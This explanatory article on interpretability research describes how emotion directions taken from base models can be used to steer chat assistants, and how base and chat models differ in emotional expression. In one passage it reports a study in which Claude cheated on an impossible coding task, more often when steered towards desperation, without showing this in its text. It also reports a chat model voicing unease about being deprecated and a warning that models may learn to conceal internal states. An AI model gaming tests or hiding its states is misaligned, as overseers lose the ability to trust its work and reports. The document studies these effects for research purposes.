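# Steering chat-tuned assistants with emotion vectors derived from base models

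## The experiment and the concepts it uses

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained in two rounds. In the first, the model learns to predict all kinds of text, including text that expresses grief or rage. In the second, it learns to answer users as a polite, even-tempered assistant. To test how the second round affected emotional language, researchers can take an internal pattern for an emotion from the first-round model and add it to the finished assistant while it runs.

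To test sadness, for example, a researcher asks the assistant "How do you feel?" and, while it computes the answer, adds the pattern that separated sad text from other text in the base model. The assistant may answer in three ways, shown here with made-up examples. It may express the emotion in its own voice ("I feel heavy today, and I can't say why"), give a disclaimer that as an AI it has no feelings ("I'm an AI, so I don't have moods, but I'm glad to help"), or become incoherent ("heavy the grey of heavy the of"). The researcher repeats the question with weaker and stronger additions and notes the strength at which each kind of answer appears.

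Real outputs are less clear-cut. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered the assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors taken from the assistant itself, not from its base model. They asked it how it felt and began its reply with the words "I feel". Without steering, it called itself "engaged and attentive". With the sad vector, it wrote of "the weight of trying to answer truthfully", which is sombre but hardly a claim to be sad. With the desperate vector, it wrote "I can't sleep or eat or feel physical pain", which is closer to a disclaimer than an expression of desperation. Coherence can also fail in more than one way. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine small models, each with vectors from its own activations, and got incoherent text from some and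 repetition ("contentment contentment") from others.

### Base model, chat model and chat template

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Although nobody sets out to teach it emotions, it will predict better if it keeps track of what each person or character feels. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer phrases a message differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

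Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, called the chat model here and the "instruct model" in many papers. Developers usually first train the model to imitate example dialogues, then use methods that favour answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character the author writes. The base model will continue a widow's letter as readily as a lottery winner's. The chat model can still do this on request, but by default it writes as the assistant, and post-training partly determines how emotional that character is.

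The chat template is the set of fixed markers that label which text is the user's and which is the chat model's. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models the same questions about themselves with and without the template, keeping the weights unchanged. With the template, 53% of the answers contained a disclaimer and 1% claimed some kind of feeling or inner life. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. Comparing a chat model in its template with a base model in plain text therefore means comparing two input formats as well as two sets of weights, so the whole difference should not be attributed to post-training alone.

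### Directions and steering

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The three chat models that Maczan steered have 28, 32 and 42 layers. At every token the model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the state at one token can draw on the states at earlier tokens but not at later ones, and that the answer comes from the state at the last token after the final layer. A researcher with access to the model can record, replace or restore any of these states.

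In the simplest method, an emotion vector is the difference between two averages. For sadness, the researcher runs the model over texts that convey sadness and averages the residual stream at some layer, then does the same for other texts and subtracts the second average from the first. This cancels much of what the two sets of texts have in common, such as grammar and subject matter. The result is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing from other text towards sad text, which is why it is also called a "direction". The vector is called base-derived or chat-derived depending on whether the activations came from the base model or the chat model.

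Steering means adding such a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Maczan added it at one middle layer, Jeong added it at every layer, and *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) adds it across the middle third of the layers. The vector's raw length is not very informative because the scale of the residual stream differs between models and layers. Relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer, is more useful.

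Two numbers are enough to show what happens. Suppose the residual stream at some layer averages (11, −2) over sad texts and (8, −6) over other texts. The sad vector is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The assistant is about to answer "How do you feel?", and its state is (8, −6), the same as for unemotional text. That state has a length of 10; let 10 also be the average length at this layer. Adding the whole vector is then steering at a relative strength of 5/10 = 0.5, and it gives

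(8, −6) + (3, 4) = (11, −2),

which is exactly where sad texts lie on average. The later layers now compute the next word from a state typical of sad text, although nothing sad has appeared in the conversation.

One can also measure how far a state lies along the sad direction by shrinking the vector to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8), multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the state, and adding the products. The unsteered state scores 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0, and the steered state scores 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5.

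### What the experiment is meant to tell apart

Suppose the base model begins to write sad answers once the score passes 4. Starting from a score of 0, steering it to do so takes a relative strength of just over 0.4. Now suppose that post-training leaves the direction unchanged but makes the later layers less responsive to it, so that the chat model writes sad answers only once the score passes 7. The base-derived vector still works in the chat model, but at a relative strength of just over 0.7. In this example, post-training preserves the internal representation of sadness but suppresses its expression, which stronger steering restores.

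Post-training might instead have changed the representation. Suppose the later layers of the chat model now read sadness along (4, −3), at a right angle to the old vector. Adding (3, 4) then changes the reading in proportion to 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. Adding ten times as much doesn't change the reading either, and stronger pushes disturb the rest of the computation until the text becomes incoherent. In a real model, the direction may turn by less than a right angle. Laubrock, who also sketches steering in two dimensions, gives the general rule that the angle between the direction and the boundary at which the answer switches determines how much a push achieves.

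So if an inherited direction restores emotional expression at some extra strength, that is evidence of a block, while failure or a different effect is evidence of a changed representation. The distinction matters in practice because, as Sofroniew and colleagues warn, training a model not to show negative emotions may leave the representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other forms of dishonesty.

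Experiments have produced both outcomes, though with directions other than emotions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took directions from base models and added them to the post-trained versions of those models. They measured the effect of a truth direction by whether the model labelled statements TRUE or FALSE. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the base-derived truth direction achieved 0.90 of the largest possible shift on statements about cities, against 0.88 for the chat model's own direction. They also tested the refusal direction, which governs whether a model declines a request. The chat model's own direction made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while the base-derived one made it refuse only 8.

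It is not obvious which of these precedents emotion follows. Emotion concepts resemble truth in that a base model needs them to predict ordinary writing. How an assistant talks about its own feelings seems more like refusal, since post-training does much to shape it. A sadness vector might therefore still represent sadness in the chat model but have little effect on what the assistant says about its own feelings.

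The superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view of post-training, holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. This view favours the idea of a block on expression. Laubrock tested a related question by asking six pairs of base and post-trained models to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Post-training mostly changed how the models turned their representations into an answer, which fits the hypothesis. But in the two models with published intermediate stages, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. A block on expression therefore need not act near the output, and a vector added at a middle layer may enter after part of the change has already taken effect.

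The evidence for emotions is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues used chat-derived vectors to read, but not steer, activations in both the base and chat versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found similar patterns just before the reply, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. However, they assumed that the vectors keep their meaning across post-training and did not measure whether the directions had moved. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that post-training reorganised emotion representations in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, making states for the same emotion more alike and states for different emotions easier to separate. In a similarly sized Gemma model from Google, the base version had the clearer structure.

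A chat model may need stronger steering for reasons other than suppression. It may respond less to added vectors of any kind, the emotion's direction may have partly rotated, or post-training may have taught the model a competing habit such as the disclaimer. Strong enough steering may also produce sad words in a model where nothing was suppressed.

The question of how much steering strength undoes the suppression of an emotion also applies only if post-training suppressed that emotion. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and chat models from three families and found that post-training amplified distress in Gemma, so there is no suppression of distress to undo in that model.

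### Representation, expression and experience

"Emotion" here can mean a represented concept, expression or felt experience. The represented concept of sadness, for example, is a pattern in the activations that occurs with sadness, whether the sad party is the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Expression is text in which the assistant shows emotion in its own voice. Felt experience is what being sad is like for whoever is sad. The steering experiment provides evidence only about representation and expression.

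An emotion representation can affect a model's behavior without the emotion showing in its text. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task with a speed requirement that no honest solution could meet. Without steering, the model cheated in 30% of attempts. With its own "desperate" vector added at a relative strength of 0.05, it cheated every time, yet the example they print shows no visible desperation in the text.

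Describing an emotion is also different from expressing one. When the same team began a reply with "He feels", about an unspecified man, the sad vector produced a description of a man who feels "very small and alone". When the reply began with "I feel", the same vectors at the same strength, 0.5, had less effect on the text's emotional tone, and the model was more likely to express doubt about whether it feels anything. Counting sad words would obscure that difference, so emotional expression has to mean emotion the assistant expresses as its own, not its descriptions of other people or its sympathy for them.

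Researchers disagree about how to describe representations that influence behaviour in this way. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person under an emotion and is driven by internal emotion concepts. They make no claim about whether the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the term is too strong. They argue that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts through an episode, whereas Claude's vectors alter the output without reorganising the processing behind it. In their view, the vectors represent the meaning of emotion words and are not emotional states. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that existing tests do not properly distinguish states that work like pleasure or displeasure from preferences,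 value judgements and role-play.

The steering experiment does not depend on settling this dispute. It requires a direction that separates sad text from other text and changes the output when a researcher adds it. Goldenberg and Gross do not deny that Claude has such directions.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) distinguishes what an emotion feels like from its causal role, and counts interventions as evidence only about causal role. Steering is an intervention, so if a sad vector makes an assistant write that it is sad, the result shows only how the vector affects the text. An assistant's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence of experience, because in Maczan's experiment, removing the chat template alone changed how often the same models denied having feelings.

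## Measuring emotional expression in both models before steering

Steering can restore an emotion only where post-training has suppressed it. To find out whether it has, the researcher first measures how often the base model and the chat-tuned model each express the emotion without steering.

The same measurement provides a target for steering. If the base model expresses sadness in 5% of its answers and the chat model in 1%, a vector that raises the chat model's rate to 5% has undone the reduction, while one that raises it to 80% has far exceeded the base model's rate.

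### Frustration in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo

Base models are hard to compare with chat models because they have not learned to take turns. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions or continue the text as a forum thread. To avoid this problem in *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders started the answer themselves and measured how each model continued it. They used the base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters.

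The openings came from conversations in which a user kept rejecting the Gemma chat model's answers until it expressed frustration. The researchers chose 20 of these frustrated answers, half of them to impossible number puzzles and half to ordinary questions such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. They cut off all 20 at the first emotional words, and made a second opening from each puzzle answer by cutting it off after 20 tokens, when the tone was still neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 then paraphrased the openings so that Gemma's style would not influence the result, and each of the six models wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

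Claude Sonnet 4 also scored the continuations, excluding the supplied opening. It picked the most negative quotation and rated it from 0 to 10. "I am confused" would score 1 or 2, and "this is crazy, i give up" 3 or 4. Repeated attempts did not count as emotion unless the wording was openly distressed. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses from the wider study, 78% of its ratings fell within one point of the originals.

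The three base models showed similar levels of frustration. On the puzzles, none averaged above 1.5. On the ordinary questions, the averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and the share of continuations scoring 5 or more was 5% for Qwen, 8% for Gemma and 14% for OLMo. Post-training increased the differences between the families, raising frustration in Gemma and lowering it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, Gemma's chat model scored 5 or more in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model, while the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo never scored that high.

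The design somewhat favors Gemma. Its chat model had already become frustrated in all 20 conversations, and the paraphrase covered only the final turn, so Gemma's earlier answers stayed in its own words. This may explain part of its lead over the other chat models. It does not easily explain why Qwen and OLMo scored lower after post-training than before on the same openings, which is the comparison that matters for steering. A researcher could look for suppressed frustration in Qwen or OLMo, but there would be little to restore because their base models were fairly calm.

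The choice of prompts can completely hide a difference like this. In conversations with repeated rejections, the average frustration score of Gemma's 27-billion-parameter chat model rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When neutral messages such as "Okay" and "Go on" replaced the rejections, its score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7. A baseline that used only questions like "How do you feel?" would have missed most of Gemma's frustration.

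### Calmer answers and calmer internal states

A drop in expressed frustration does not show whether the internal state changed too. Soligo and colleagues examined this in a version of Gemma's chat model that they had retrained to be calmer. They did not check the original pairs of base and chat models, so it is unknown whether the internal states of Qwen and OLMo changed.

They retrained Gemma by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. To get calm answers, they added reassurance to the puzzles ("Stay positive"), kept only answers that scored 0 or 1, then deleted the reassurance. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated answers with calm ones.

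A single pass through the 280 pairs cut the share of answers scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to ordinary questions, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training it only to imitate calm answers did not work. The successful method did not teach the model to recover from frustration, however. When the researchers started it deep inside an extremely frustrated answer, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same share as the base model's.

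Two checks suggest that the retraining changed more than the wording. In the first, the researchers retrained only some of the layers. Retraining layers 40 onwards had little effect, while retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining all of them. If the retraining had only suppressed emotional words at the output, changing the last layers should have been enough.

In the second check, they converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for the words the model might write next, and averaged the scores of words for each of six basic emotions, including anger and sadness. When both versions of Gemma processed the same frustrated conversation, anger in the original averaged 0.6 standard deviations above its usual level by the end of the first turn. In the retrained version, neither anger nor sadness averaged more than 0.2 standard deviations above its usual level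 at any point. This method detects an emotion by the words it makes likely, so it could miss a state that influences the model without making emotional words more likely. Soligo and colleagues caution that hidden emotions are hard to detect, because a measurement can only be checked against the sentiment of the text.

A lowered internal state also complicates the steering test. In the earlier two-number example, the chat model started from a sadness score of 0 and needed a push of just over 7 because its later layers had become less responsive. Suppose instead that the later layers still respond at 4, as in the base model, but post-training has lowered the starting score to −3. This model also needs a push of just over 7. Only measuring the starting score can distinguish the two cases.

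### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues used chat-derived vectors to measure such starting points in the base and chat versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote each prompt as a transcript with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" and measured at the colon after "Assistant". At that token the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of its answer, so the answer cannot affect the measurement.

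The measure was cosine similarity, which is the score from the two-number example divided by the length of the state. It ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of the residual stream. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally challenging, such as a message from a lonely user who has stopped talking to friends or a question about Claude's retirement.

The base and chat models had broadly similar emotional profiles, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The team then calculated how much each emotion's value had changed from the base model to the chat model on each set of prompts. These two sets of changes correlated at 0.90. Post-training had shifted the model's starting point in much the same way on both sets, though somewhat further on the challenging prompts.

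The direction of the shift is surprising for a cheerful assistant. Averaged over all prompts, these were some of the values:

| Emotion vector | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 |
| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |

The numbers are small, but the highest value for any emotion in the chat model is only 0.050, for "empathetic". Post-training mostly raised quiet emotions and lowered lively ones, whether pleasant or unpleasant. "Serene" and "gloomy" both rose, "spiteful" fell further than any other emotion on the list, and anger hardly changed. Sadness would therefore be a poor choice for testing suppression in this model, since its vector is more active after post-training. Playfulness or exuberance would be better.

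Some of the shift may come from the prompt format. Post-training teaches a chat model that its answer begins after the "Assistant" label, whereas a base model treats the label as just part of a transcript. If the two models process the colon after that label differently, the difference will appear on every prompt, which could also produce a correlation of 0.90.

The comparison relies on the chat-derived vectors meaning the same thing in the base model. A further experiment supports this, in which the team had the base model choose between pairs of activities and steered it with chat-derived vectors while it processed the descriptions. As expected, "blissful" made an activity more attractive and "hostile" made it less so. Across emotions, the effect of steering matched the correlation between the emotion and the model's unsteered preferences about as well in the base model (0.87) as in the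 chat model (0.85). However, choosing between activities is very different from expressing a feeling.

The answers also go against the usual expectation. The team asked both models how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic might deprecate them (withdraw them from service). The base model said it was not sure how it felt but would accept the decision, and added, "I don't have personal desires or fears about my own existence." The chat model wrote that, if it had something like continuous experience, "there's something unsettling about obsolescence". Internally, the "brooding" vector was much more active in the chat model than in the base model, and the "cheerful" vector was much less active.

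When both answers are scored for emotional expression and disclaimers, the base model's answer contains a disclaimer and hardly any emotion, while the chat model's expresses guarded unease with no outright disclaimer. Post-training therefore made the answer more emotional, the opposite of what someone might assume after seeing only the chat model's answer.

When a user called Claude basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was "flattered" and then that it was "just an AI". The chat model replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The base model's reply expresses a feeling and plays down its own status within a few sentences, so it cannot be placed on a single scale from disclaimer to expression. These individual answers do not show how often either model responds this way.

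### Why base models already disclaim

A base model continues whatever kind of document its prompt appears to be. A page with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" and a question about Anthropic looks like a conversation with a chatbot, and chatbots in such conversations often deny having feelings. Claude's base model described itself as created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a phrase it presumably picked up from text about earlier assistants. A 2024 blog post, *base llms refuse too*, describes base models that refused harmful requests in the style of a chatbot, and suggests that they learned to do so from ChatGPT's answers on the web or from instruction data that developers mixed into pretraining.

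Such phrases are still rare in pretraining data. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often "as an AI language model" occurs in several collections of training text. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, which contains 383 billion tokens from before chatbot transcripts were common. In Dolma, a later and larger collection, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or roughly 700 times in all. In the example dialogues used to post-train the open model OLMo 2, it occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens.

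The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model had learned that chatbots talk this way but did not do so by default. Šekrst asked it questions about inner life in several formats at many points during its pretraining. When the prompt was a plain question followed by "A:", it spoke as an AI in 0.8% of its continuations. Of all the continuations in which it spoke as an AI, 74% came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. So whether a base model disclaims depends heavily on which speaker the prompt suggests, and a prompt labelled "Assistant" suggests a chatbot.

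How to interpret a yes or no answer also depends on who is speaking. When asked plainly about its inner life, the finished OLMo 2 base model denied having one in 41% of answers and affirmed it in 30%, compared with 59% and 8% for the chat model. But the base model spoke as an AI in only 1.8% of its continuations, so most of its denials cannot be an AI's disclaimer that machines have no feelings. Its affirmations are equally ambiguous, because "I feel terrible" in a base model's continuation may be spoken by a patient or a character in a novel. Such a sentence is no evidence that the model would have an AI assistant express emotion.

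Maczan also put his questions about the self, in plain text, to the base versions of his eight chat models, which have one to nine billion parameters. The base models disclaimed in 12% of their answers, about twice as often as they claimed some kind of feeling or inner life (5.5%).

Post-training can also add emotional language. Plisiecki and colleagues gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of base and post-trained versions (*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, 2026). In 62 of the pairs, the post-trained model described itself as warmer, more absorbed and more inclined to find meaning in things than the base model did. Post-training also made models less likely to claim experiences that developers tend to treat as unsafe, though they still readily attributed those experiences to others. These results suggest that an assistant may be more willing than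 its base model to say it enjoys a conversation and less willing to say it is suffering.

Whether a base model is more expressive than its chat version therefore depends on the model and the emotion. The Qwen and OLMo base models express more frustration, but the pattern doesn't hold for frustration in Gemma, for Claude's answer about retirement, or for warmth in most of the questionnaire pairs. A researcher has to check for the difference in each model and emotion before building an experiment on it.

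### A baseline procedure

The researcher first gives both models the same prompts in two formats, plain text and the chat template. A base model may write nonsense if the template's markers were rare or absent in its training data. In that case, simple labels such as "Human" and "Assistant" are the nearest substitute.

Maczan's averages show why both formats are necessary, even though he did not test the base models with a template. The base models claimed feelings or an inner life less often than the chat models did in plain text, but more often than the chat models did with the template. Comparing the models only in plain text would suggest that post-training had made them more expressive, while comparing plain-text base models with templated chat models would suggest suppression. Šekrst found that the reduction in OLMo 2 also depended on the template. Without it, the chat model affirmed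 an inner life in 32% of answers, close to the base model's 30%. Since steering experiments usually aim to change the assistant people talk to, researchers should try to restore expression in the templated chat model. The plain-text results help explain where the reduction comes from.

The prompts should include direct questions about feelings, situations that would provoke the emotion in a person, and factual questions as a control. For frustration, the situations need several turns of rejection. Supplying the first few words of the answer, as Soligo and colleagues did, helps keep a base model on task. Only the text the model adds should count toward the measurement.

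Any system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, has to stay the same throughout, because a difference in prompts could easily be mistaken for an effect of post-training. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), Zhang and Zhong tested chat models without a system prompt and with the instruction "You are very emotional." Without a prompt, the models kept a professional tone and expressed little negative emotion. The instruction made their replies much more sorrowful, including those to users who were not sad.

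Each answer then gets separate scores for emotional expression, disclaimers and coherence, and a note of whom "I" refers to. An answer can be both expressive and disclaiming, as one from Claude's base model was when a user praised it. Answers should be of similar length, because a judge looking for the most emotional sentence has more to choose from in a long answer. People should check a sample of the scores. In Maczan's study, an AI judge and a human annotator agreed perfectly about disclaimers, but disclaimers are easy to recognise from their wording. It is harder to tell whether a sentence expresses the assistant's own sadness or sympathy with the user's, so that judgement needs a separate check.

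The number of answers matters because the rates are low. Maczan collected 100 answers to questions about the self from each model in each format. Suppose that a base model expresses emotion at a rate of 5.5% and its chat model at 1%. With 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.055 × 0.945/100 + 0.01 × 0.99/100) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 4.5 points could plausibly be chance. With 400 answers from each, the standard error halves to about 1.2 points and the gap becomes clear. Repeated answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so in practice the researcher needs more than this calculation suggests, preferably from additional prompts.

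Finally, the researcher records the residual stream at the last token before each answer. Once the emotion vectors exist, the researcher can use these recordings to calculate both models' starting scores on every emotion. If the base model expresses an emotion more often than the templated chat model, steering can be used to try to reverse that reduction. If the chat model expresses the emotion as often or more often, steering can still show what the vector does, but the steering strength needed to produce the emotion cannot measure suppression.

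## Deriving emotion vectors from a base model

If the baseline shows that post-training reduced an emotion, the researcher needs a vector for that emotion from the base model. Several recent studies follow a method that Sofroniew and colleagues developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model that wrote the emotional stories itself. The arithmetic works equally well in a base model, but a person or another model usually has to write the stories.

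### The recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in all. The topics are the same for every emotion, so differences in subject matter largely cancel out later.

The team ran each story through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They averaged it from the 50th token onward, since the opening of a story may not yet reveal the emotion. If hₜ is the residual stream at token t of a story with n tokens, the story's average is

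a = (h₅₀ + h₅₁ + … + hₙ) / (n − 49).

Averaging a over all the stories for emotion e gives mₑ, and averaging mₑ over all the emotions gives g. The raw vector is the difference:

vₑ = mₑ − g.

Raw vectors sometimes responded to features of the text that had nothing to do with emotion. To remove these, the team ran the model on neutral transcripts and calculated the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They kept enough components to account for 50% of the variance and subtracted the part of each vector that lay along them. If the components are p₁ to pₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

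cₑ = vₑ − (vₑ · p₁)p₁ − … − (vₑ · pₖ)pₖ.

The dot stands for the score from the earlier two-number example.

Take a model whose residual stream has three numbers, and stories about three emotions with these averages:

sad (9, 9, 10), happy (2, 1, 9), angry (7, 2, 11).

The mean of the three is (6, 4, 10), so the raw sad vector is (9, 9, 10) − (6, 4, 10) = (3, 5, 0). The third number is high in sad stories, but no higher than average, so it drops out. Now suppose that neutral texts vary mostly along (0, 0.6, 0.8), perhaps because some are more formal than others. The raw vector scores 3 × 0 + 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 along that direction. Removing 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives

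(3, 5, 0) − (0, 1.8, 2.4) = (3, 3.2, −2.4),

which scores 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0 along the neutral direction. Adding the cleaned vector therefore moves the state towards sadness without moving it along the direction for formality. Its length has also fallen, from about 5.8 to 5, so the researcher has to calculate relative strength from the cleaned vector.

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes whatever the stories have in common, including that they are all emotional. The resulting sad vector points from emotion in general towards sadness. If post-training suppressed emotional language as a whole, this vector may not fully restore it. Subtracting the average of neutral texts instead would keep the component shared by all emotions, but would make the vectors for different emotions more alike.

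### Reading stories instead of writing them

A base model asked for a sad story may produce a list of writing exercises instead. Activations recorded during that text would carry the label "sad" but have little to do with sadness. The model can still process a sad story that someone else has written.

Jeong compared the two methods in small models using 20 emotions. In the generation method, the model wrote 10 stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activations at the midpoint of each story. In the comprehension method, the model processed three prewritten passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activations at the last token. Both methods used a middle layer and subtracted the average for neutral text. Jeong scored each method by the average cosine similarity between its vectors for different emotions, so a lower score means better separation.

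| Model | Version | Generated stories | Prewritten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.439 | 0.597 |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 0.442 | 0.601 |

Generated stories gave better separation in every model that Jeong tested both ways. In the 3B Llama, however, the advantage was large in the chat model but almost absent in the base model, as one would expect if the base model often failed to write the requested story. Mistral's base and chat models scored about the same.

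The base-model results for generated stories should be read with caution. Jeong's method section restricts generation to chat models, but the results include generation scores for three base models without explaining how those models wrote usable stories. Jeong also tested whether the difference between the methods was statistically significant in only one model, the chat version of SmolLM2 1.7B. The methods also differ in more than who wrote the text, since one used 10 texts and a token in the middle, while the other used three texts and the last token.

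A good separation score does not prove that the vectors represent emotions, because random directions in a space this large would also have an average similarity close to 0. The score is also of little use for vectors made by the original recipe. Those vectors add up to zero across the emotions, which forces their average similarity close to 0 however well they capture each emotion. Jeong's subtraction of neutral text instead raises the average similarity, because every vector keeps whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text. This may be one reason why even "happy" and "sad" never pointed in opposite directions in Jeong's models. Jeong attributes the result partly to the models' limited capacity.

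Jeong recommends using prewritten text for base models. When a base model is compared with a chat model, both should process the same text, even though the chat model could write its own. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extended the work to six pairs of base and chat models and found that results were very sensitive to the procedure. Vector sets from generated and prewritten text correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama 3.1. Changing the settings within the generation method reduced agreement to 0.02–0.03 in both, and storing the model's numbers at lower precision also changed the results considerably. Without identical texts, settings and precision, a researcher could easily mistake a difference in procedure for an effect of post-training.

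### A public set from Gemma 2 27B

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides the most complete public set of base-derived vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the original design. The base version of Gemma 2 27B then processed them as plain text. Hollowell checked 300 of the stories without a second reader and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. None of the 300 used the word for its own emotion.

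The download, *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, contains raw and cleaned vectors for each of the 171 emotions at each of the model's 46 layers. Each vector has 4,608 numbers. Claude wrote 500 neutral dialogues between a person and an AI for the cleaning. Removing the dialogues' main components from the raw vectors reduced their variance by 18%.

At layer 31, the vectors are arranged much like human judgements of emotion. The direction along which they differ most correlates at 0.72 with people's ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) for 45 of the emotions. The second direction correlates at 0.67 with ratings of arousal (how agitated or energetic an emotion is). The correlations for Claude were 0.81 and 0.66.

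The vocabulary of the stories already contains much of this arrangement. Before its first layer, a language model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on context. Hollowell applied the whole recipe to these embeddings, without running the model. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31, and the correlation with valence was 0.48. Only arousal was largely missing, with a correlation of 0.18.

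*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) then applied the recipe to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes. One test split the 100 topics into two halves and checked whether an emotion's vector from one half was closest to the same emotion's vector from the other. Within a single model, it was for 88–92% of the emotions. Simple word counts, without a model, matched about 88%, and did just as well after Hollowell removed the names of the emotions. The vectors are consistent across topics, but the vocabulary of sad or angry fiction is about as consistent.

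A vector that mainly reflects sad vocabulary could make an assistant use sad words without expressing sadness as its own. The public set includes the embedding-only vectors, so researchers can steer with them as a control. If they restore as much emotional expression as the layer 31 vectors, the effect does not depend on anything the model computes from context.

### Emotion as Claude writes it

Hollowell warns that the vectors show how base Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in short fiction. Because a post-trained model wrote the text used to select the directions, a vector derived from a base model may still reflect a chat model's idea of emotion.

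Using stories written by Claude to derive the vectors could bias the steering experiment. Post-training made quiet emotions more active in Claude and lively ones less active. If Claude also writes exuberant characters with some restraint, the "exuberant" vector from base Gemma will represent restrained exuberance. Steering the Gemma chat model with it might then produce only a mild effect, which the researcher could misread as strong suppression or a changed representation. No one has measured how restrained Claude's stories are compared with human ones, so the size of this bias is unknown.

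The choice of model to write the stories affects the vectors. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then ran both sets through both models. The vectors captured valence about equally well with either set. Their correlation with arousal reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model processed them. The sets were small, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones, so the exact figures may change with a larger collection.

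Hollowell found that the arrangement of the vectors reappears outside Claude's stories. In 723 documents from web text, books and chat logs, pairs of emotions with similar vectors tended to be active at the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91. However, two vectors that point almost the same way will be active together on nearly any text, so this result is weak evidence that the vectors capture emotion as people write it.

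A better safeguard is to derive a second set of vectors from human writing. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used 7,417 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. The paper used them with chat models, but a base model can process the same comments. The comments are too short to allow skipping the first 49 tokens, and they do not share a fixed list of topics, so the vectors may partly reflect subject matter. If vectors from Claude's stories and from human comments have similar effects on the assistant, it matters less who wrote the text.

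### Choosing a layer

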